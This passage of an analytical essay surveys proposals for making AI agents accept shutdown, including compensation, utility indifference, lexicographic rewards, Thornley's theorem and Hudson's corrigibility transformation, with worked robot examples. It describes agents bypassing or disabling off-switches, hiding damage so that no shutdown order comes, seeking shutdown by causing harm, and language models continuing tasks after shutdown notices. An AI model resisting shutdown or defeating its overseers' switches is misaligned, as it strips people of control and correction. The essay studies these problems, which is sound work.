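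The robot can disable the switch and learn elsewhere only if it has time to learn, but it doesn't necessarily need any later work. Even with a V of 0, it might prefer another source that was more reliable than the human or took fewer resources to consult. When consulting the human takes no resources and her answer is always correct, no other source can do better in the current round, so only V can give the robot a strict reason to disable the switch.

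Fully updated deference is the objection that depends most directly on what happens later. If the AI with two remaining theories has no time to find out which is right, it does best to accept shutdown, which is worth 60, because guessing is worth only 50. Shutdown is also the better choice if finding out would use up more than 40 of the 100 units, since fewer than 60 would remain.

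## Agents designed so that later rounds do not outweigh the order

In most of the games so far, the robot maximised the human's utility, and whether it deferred depended on the rules and the numbers. A designer can also change what the robot maximises, so that the future value V no longer gives it a reason to avoid the switch. Proposals for doing this differ mainly in how they treat V.

### Paying the robot for the rounds it loses

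One option is to compensate the robot for the rounds it loses whenever it shuts down. Suppose, as before, that watering the plants is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, that the owner is short-sighted, that the switch is binding, and that V is 10. The compensation amounts in the table are invented.

| Payment on shutdown | Defer | Bypass | Switch itself off | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
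| 0 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 0 | Bypass |
| 5 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 5 | Bypass |
| 10 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 10 | Defer |
| 12 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 12 | Switch itself off |

With a payment of 5, the robot still bypasses the owner, and with a payment of 12, it switches itself off before doing any work. With a payment of 10, every outcome is worth 10 units more than in the one-round game, so Δ returns to its one-round value of 0.1.

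The payment doesn't have to equal V exactly. Deferring is best for any payment between V − 1 and V + 1, which is 9 to 11 when V is 10. But the width of this range depends only on what is at stake in today's action, not on V, so the designer can misjudge V by 10% when it is 10 but by only 0.1% when it is 1,000. The payment also has to fall as the run goes on, because a robot that can still receive 10 when its remaining work is worth only 5 does best to switch itself off.

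All of this changes only the robot's score. When the owner presses the switch, she still loses the later work, and her expected payoff from a robot that defers is 9.9 with or without the payment.

With the right payment, 10, the robot is still indifferent between deferring and disabling the switch but heeding the owner's verdict, because both earn 10.9. Raising the payment to 10.5 makes deferring the better choice, at 10.95. But on a day with nothing useful to do, the robot would then rather be off, for 10.5, than idle and keep its future work, for 10. So in this example the designer can't make the robot strictly prefer a working switch without also making it prefer shutdown to idling. Soares and colleagues considered a preference for shutdown potentially very dangerous, because a robot that wants to be off and can't press its own switch might deliberately do harm to get somebody to press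 it.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building machines that want to be off. If such a machine can reach its off button, it presses the button and does nothing else. The paper treats this as a tripwire, since a machine that worked out how to escape human control would shut down instead of harming anyone. It acknowledges that such a machine might manipulate people, but argues that this problem is not so serious.

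### Utility indifference

A designer who uses a fixed payment has to estimate V, but *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposes a way to calculate the adjustment from the AI's own utility function instead. Armstrong imagined a person ready to use a detonator to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would take control of the detonator before defecting. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would have no reason to do so.

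Armstrong's method needs an event X, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if it comes out one way. The method groups all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, it adjusts the utility of every world where the explosion happens by subtracting the average utility of the explosion worlds and adding the average utility of the others, so that the two averages become equal. Armstrong proves that an AI maximising the adjusted utility makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of the explosion. Arbital's *Utility indifference* states the aim more broadly as an AI that wants to preserve the switch, even if it can modify itself, and wants neither to prevent a press nor to cause one.

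The proof relies on X being independent of everything before it, but the owner in the Off-Switch Game presses because the watering would do harm, so it is unclear which outcomes the adjustment should equalise. Soares and colleagues set the compensation for a press equal to the utility available if nobody presses. In the example this is 11, because the owner lets the robot continue only when watering is worth +1, and deferring then ties with the robot switching itself off. A designer could instead give the robot what it would have got by overwatering the plants and carrying on, which is 9, and deferring then ties with bypassing. The robot keeps the full 0.1 that it gained from the owner's advice in the one-round game only if the compensation covers just the later rounds.

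Indifference has other gaps. Rubi Hudson notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a robot rewarded according to its own estimate of V gains by inflating that estimate just before shutdown. Hudson adds that the method does not stop the robot from creating new agents that resist shutdown. Armstrong had already warned that an AI redesigning itself might formally keep the adjustment but change something else that defeats its purpose.

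### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi leaves V in place but adds rewards for safe behaviour that are meant to outweigh it. The robot's reward in each round is a weighted sum of five components. The weights in the table are invented examples for a task worth between −1 and +1.

| Component | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's answer, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 10 |
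| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as if the robot had done nothing, down to −1 otherwise | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the robot says is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Caution | 0 if the robot's move leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, down to −1 otherwise | 5 |
| Task | What the outcome is worth to the human | 1 |

Nayebi's conditions on the weights ensure that no combination of lower-ranked rewards can make up for failing to defer. With these weights, a robot that acts alone without waiting loses 20 units of deference reward. It can gain at most 19 in return: 12 from truthfulness, 5 from caution and 2 from the task. The other conditions protect truthfulness and caution in a similar way.

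The single-round theorem concerns a version of Garber and colleagues' game in which the assistant can also send messages. If the weights meet the theorem's conditions, then under every optimal policy the assistant waits for the human whenever it can, leaves the switch as likely to work as before, says only true things and minimizes its side effects. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can.

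The robot now defers because waiting earns it the deference reward, rather than because the human's answer is informative. It earns that reward even if she can tell it nothing new. Nayebi points out that the result therefore holds regardless of what each player can see or how often the human makes mistakes. In the file-deletion example, an assistant built this way asks about both kinds of code, which earns 2 on average if it also tells her which kind it has, but only 1 if it doesn't.

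An agent that waits for the human's answer does not help her if the answer is bad, and Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. To show that the human's payoff is at least zero, he has to assume, as Carey and Everitt did, that she is vigilant and that shutdown gives her an average payoff of at least zero.

This kind of design also faces an older objection. Soares and colleagues rejected explicit penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for forms of tampering that the penalty does not cover. Large weights do not remove that reason, because they discourage tampering only when the switch-access and caution components register it. Any interference those components miss still lets the robot reach its later rounds.

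### The same ranking over many rounds

Nayebi extends the guarantee to a game of T rounds with discount factor γ, in which the robot may also create other agents, all of which inherit its five components. The theorem allows for two errors. The *model error*, ε_model, is the most by which the learned reward for a round can differ from the intended one. The *control error*, ε_ctrl, is how far the robot's policy falls short of the best policy. The probability that the robot ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

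(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

where C is larger when the safety margins between the weights are smaller.

The bound holds only if each margin exceeds 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the five weights when the task is worth between −1 and +1. The margin that protects caution is always smaller than the weight on caution, and the weights on the four safety components must add up to more than 4.5 times that weight, so the condition can be met only if γ is below 0.1. The theorem therefore covers only robots that give all later rounds together, however many there are, less than one ninth of the weight of the present one.

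The condition is needed because the deference reward, which was meant to outweigh V, can become part of V. Suppose that the robot has the weights in the table and a γ of 0.9, that it earns the deference reward only while it is on, and that acting alone blocks the switch for just one round. If it expects no presses after today, its later deference is worth 10 × 9 = 90, and a one-in-two chance of a press today puts 45 of this at risk. Acting alone loses 20 units of deference reward and at most 14 from the other components, a total of at most 34. The robot therefore does better to bypass the human today so that it can go on deferring to her on later days.

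Within the permitted range, the bound also weakens quickly as rounds are added. With γ just below 0.1 and five rounds, the sum of powers of 1/γ is about 11,000, so the rest of the expression must be below about one in a million to guarantee a failure probability under 1%. The second part of the theorem uses a meter that runs from 0 to 1 as people gradually lose control of the robot. If no safety failure occurs, the probability that the meter passes a level λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.5 and T = 10, this upper bound is 98.8%.

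The guarantee that the human benefits is even weaker. As printed, it requires the expected task reward in every round to be at least the highest reward the task can give. The robot would have to achieve that maximum every time, and the formula then allows no error.

These problems concern what the theorem proves, but a robot with the five components might still behave well under less demanding conditions. Nayebi does not offer the framework as a ready solution for current language models. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility after someone has tampered with it, although checking a limited number of rounds is feasible.

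### A rule that no number of tasks can outweigh

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that any finite reward for obedience fails once there are enough tasks. Suppose the household robot gets a bonus of 25 for complying with a shutdown order, and each later round is worth 2.4. The bonus is enough in the first round of a ten-round game, where the robot gives up 21.6 by shutting down. In the first round of a hundred-round game, it would give up 237.6, so it does better by disobeying.

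An infinite bonus doesn't help either. A robot that receives infinity plus 1 for one task and infinity plus 2 for another cannot tell which is better, so it would obey but be useless. The paper therefore gives up the *Archimedean property* of ordinary numbers, that enough copies of any positive amount exceed any other amount. It instead uses a *lexicographic utility*, which scores each outcome with a list of numbers and compares the lists one position at a time, the way words are alphabetized. The first number records whether the robot complied with the human's shutdown instruction. The second records how well it did its tasks and matters only if the first numbers are equal.

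The value of being off must also depend on what the human has ordered. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that this is necessary for the robot never to block a shutdown she wants or cause one she doesn't, and for its preferences about shutdown to be independent of its preferences about tasks. A robot might fail to learn this from examples, because if they don't record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, it learns whichever preference was more common and applies it everywhere. The paper recommends building in the obedience level and letting the robot learn only about the tasks.

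The argument against a finite bonus assumes that the value of the robot's tasks can grow without limit. If the discount factor is 0.9 and each round is worth at most 2.4, V cannot exceed 21.6, so a bonus of 25 is enough however long the run.

A more serious difficulty is that giving absolute priority to obeying an order does not remove the incentive to prevent the order. The robot in this model chooses after the human has given her instruction, but in a longer game it might influence whether she gives one. Suppose the robot has damaged a plant and expects the owner to order a shutdown if she notices. If she orders it and the robot complies, the robot gets full marks for obedience and 0 for later work. If the robot hides the plant and she gives no order, it also gets full marks for obedience, since it has disobeyed nothing, and 10 for later work. The obedience scores tie, so V decides, and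 the robot hides the plant.

The paper also acknowledges that strict priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. According to the paper, "shut down when told" is easier to rank first, because the instruction is fairly clear and people can prepare for the consequences, for example by keeping a pilot on board in case somebody turns off the autopilot.

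### Thornley's theorem

According to Thornley's theorem, an agent that prefers to stay on reliably prevents a press of the shutdown button, and an agent that prefers the outcome it expects after a press reliably causes one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it interferes and 100% if it presses the button itself, and that continuing is worth 10 and shutdown 0. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5, interfering 9 and pressing 0, so the agent interferes.

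The theorem does not need utilities in numbers. In Thorstad's restatement, it makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes.
- Shifting probability between outcomes it likes equally makes no difference to it.
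- It plans by predicting what it would do later and working backwards.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what results.

Because the chance of a press in this model does not depend on whether the agent is about to do harm, the compensated robot's tolerance of 1 unit either way disappears. If the compensation is even slightly too low, the agent interferes, and if it is even slightly too high, the agent presses the button.

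### No preference between short and long runs

Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between runs of equal length. Such an agent prefers ten rounds worth 10 to ten rounds worth 9, but has no preference between ten rounds worth 10 and one round worth 0.

Lacking a preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent, a small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it, which is why compensation has to be so accurate in Thornley's setting. An agent that lacks a preference between the ten-round run and the one-round run still lacks one if the longer run becomes worth 11, or 1,000. However large V is, it therefore gives the agent no reason to extend its run.

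An agent with no preference between run lengths still has to choose one. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to choose at random between the available lengths. The agents collected coins on small grids and could extend a run by stepping on a button. Cullen and colleagues scored each agent on *neutrality* and *usefulness*. Neutrality is highest when every length is equally likely. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent can expect to collect in a run of a given length, as a share of the most it could collect in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

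Thorstad objects that an agent can do well on the second score while losing a lot. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short run and 10 in a long one. An agent that always extends its run collects 10. A neutral agent collects 1 half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 5.5, but both agents get full marks for usefulness. If the long run offers 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5, so it gives up 49.5 coins instead of 4.5. With two possible lengths, the loss never exceeds half of what the agent could have collected, but with ten it can approach nine tenths.

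The objection also applies to household work. If a flat battery ends the run, a robot with no preference about how long the run lasts has no reason to recharge, even though nobody wants it to stop. The design removes both the robot's preference for continuing and its preference for avoiding a shutdown order, since both are preferences for a longer run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which the expected number of coins measures better. Thorstad thinks they give up some competence to get the behaviour they want at shutdown.

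Hudson raises a separate problem. As Hudson understands the proposal, the agent decides as though it could not affect how long it will run, so results that follow only from very unlikely events can dominate its choice. For example, a plan that has a one in a thousand chance of keeping the agent running, and earns 1,000 if it does and nothing otherwise, is worth 1 on average. An agent that gives a short run and a long run equal weight whatever it does would value the plan at 500 and choose it over a safe plan worth 10.

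### Choosing the action as if shutdown could be refused

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* changes an existing goal so that a robot pursuing it accepts shutdown, or any other change to the goal made through proper channels. It separates the choice of action from the choice to accept shutdown. The robot is given a way to refuse shutdown without penalty. For each action, it estimates how well it would achieve the original goal, in this round and all later ones, if it took that action and refused shutdown. That estimate becomes its entire reward for the action, and it receives a small separate bonus for accepting shutdown.

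Suppose the robot's work is worth 10 if it carries on, unplugging the off switch reduces this by 1, the chance of a shutdown request is one in two, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Work, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Unplug, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

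Under the original goal, the robot does best by working and refusing shutdown. If it could not refuse, it would unplug the switch. After the transformation, unplugging wastes 1 unit, because the estimate is already calculated as if shutdown won't happen. The bonus then leads the robot to accept shutdown.

V is still part of every estimate, so the robot continues to plan for the long term. But V counts equally whether or not the robot accepts shutdown, so a very small bonus for accepting is enough to make that the better choice, even if V is in the thousands. The designer doesn't have to calculate V either, because the same estimate appears in both rewards and the robot still does better by accepting even if the estimate is wrong.

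The plant-watering robot would ask for the owner's verdict and follow it, which is worth 10.9 if the robot can refuse shutdown. It would then shut down if she pressed the off switch. Her actual expected payoff would be 9.9, because she is short-sighted and presses the switch one time in ten.

Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that does not value resisting change for its own sake. Until the first shutdown or update signal, the transformed robot also achieves as much of the original goal as the untransformed one, assuming the world responds to both in the same way. People might behave differently towards a robot they can correct, though Hudson expects that to be an advantage.

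The guarantee does not stop the robot from disabling the switch when doing so leaves its payoff unchanged or raises it. If unplugging did not reduce the robot's payoff, both actions in the table would earn 10.1 with shutdown accepted, and the robot would have no reason to leave the plug alone. Hudson therefore recommends designing the signals so that disrupting them lowers the robot's payoff. But a robot that could gain 0.2 by cutting through the switch's cable on its way to the plants would do so, and would still receive the bonus for accepting any order that reached it. This behavior satisfies Hudson's definition of corrigibility, which requires only that the robot act as it would if its goal were certain to persist, not that it protect the switch.

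Hudson extends the idea to robots that build other robots by letting an update to a new robot go through only if that robot and all its predecessors accept it. Hudson describes the model as stylised, since it assumes that designers can identify which actions create a new agent that resists correction.

Hudson tested the basic version in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down on the way to its goal, and it could disable them. Ideally, it would disable the tile that sent improper signals and leave the proper one working. The transformed agent usually did this. An ordinary agent almost never did, and neither did agents that Hudson gave an extra reward for accepting updates or hard-coded to accept them. In the second, picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent came closest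 to the intended behaviour, but an agent with a large reward for updates also did well. Hudson has not yet shown that the method works with large language models, and points out that an agent may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it.

### Whether the problem justifies the price

Thorstad questions how much of this engineering is necessary. He asks whether an agent would resist shutdown if its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe and somebody had told it to stop. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything, but those preferences might change once someone gives it a command. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to, because the command changes what it prefers.

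He gives two reasons why it might. First, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, which is the original argument of the Off-Switch Game. Second, an agent that cares about human preferences would treat tampering with the shutdown button differently if someone had already asked the agent to stop, so it would violate the last of Thornley's six assumptions.

How much evidence the agent needs before it accepts shutdown depends on V, the value of carrying on if all is well. If carrying on is worth −D when the human's warning is right, the agent should accept shutdown when the probability of disaster is above V/(V + D). With a V of 10 and a D of 1,000, the request needs to raise that probability to only about 1%. This supports Thorstad, since the threshold falls as the catastrophe gets worse. If V is also 1,000, however, the threshold is 50%. The calculation also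 uses the agent's own estimate of D, which may be wrong. Carey's robot with the sign error assigned a high value to the disastrous action, so no request could have persuaded it to shut down.

Thorstad's second reason does not depend on V in this way, but it does require the agent to care about being told to stop. Thornley had argued that it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering with their shutdown buttons, and hard to align them fully. Thorstad replies that such training is necessary only if the agent would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore emphatic requests to stop, and that Thornley has not shown that it would be. An agent can be far from perfectly aligned without being that indifferent to people.

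The evidence from existing systems is mixed. Some language models have continued unfinished tasks despite a shutdown notice, but Thorstad reports that clearer instructions greatly reduced this. *ShutdownMod* (2026) notes that uncertainty about who sent a request can also affect whether a model stops.

If resistance is rarer than the theorems suggest, designers may be giving up value for protection they don't need. Thorstad calls this loss a *safety tax*, and his main example is the neutral agent that gives up coins. Its size depends on the design. In the watering example, a robot with the right compensation and one with Hudson's transformation both leave the owner with 9.9, 1 less than she gets from a robot that disables the switch and takes her advice. She loses that 1 only by pressing the switch herself, whereas the neutral agent loses coins even when nobody wants it to stop.

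Whether a working switch is worth losing 1 unit depends on how likely the owner is to need it for something the robot has misjudged. If a robot she could not turn off might do 1,000 units of harm, the switch is worth the loss when the chance of that harm is above one in a thousand.
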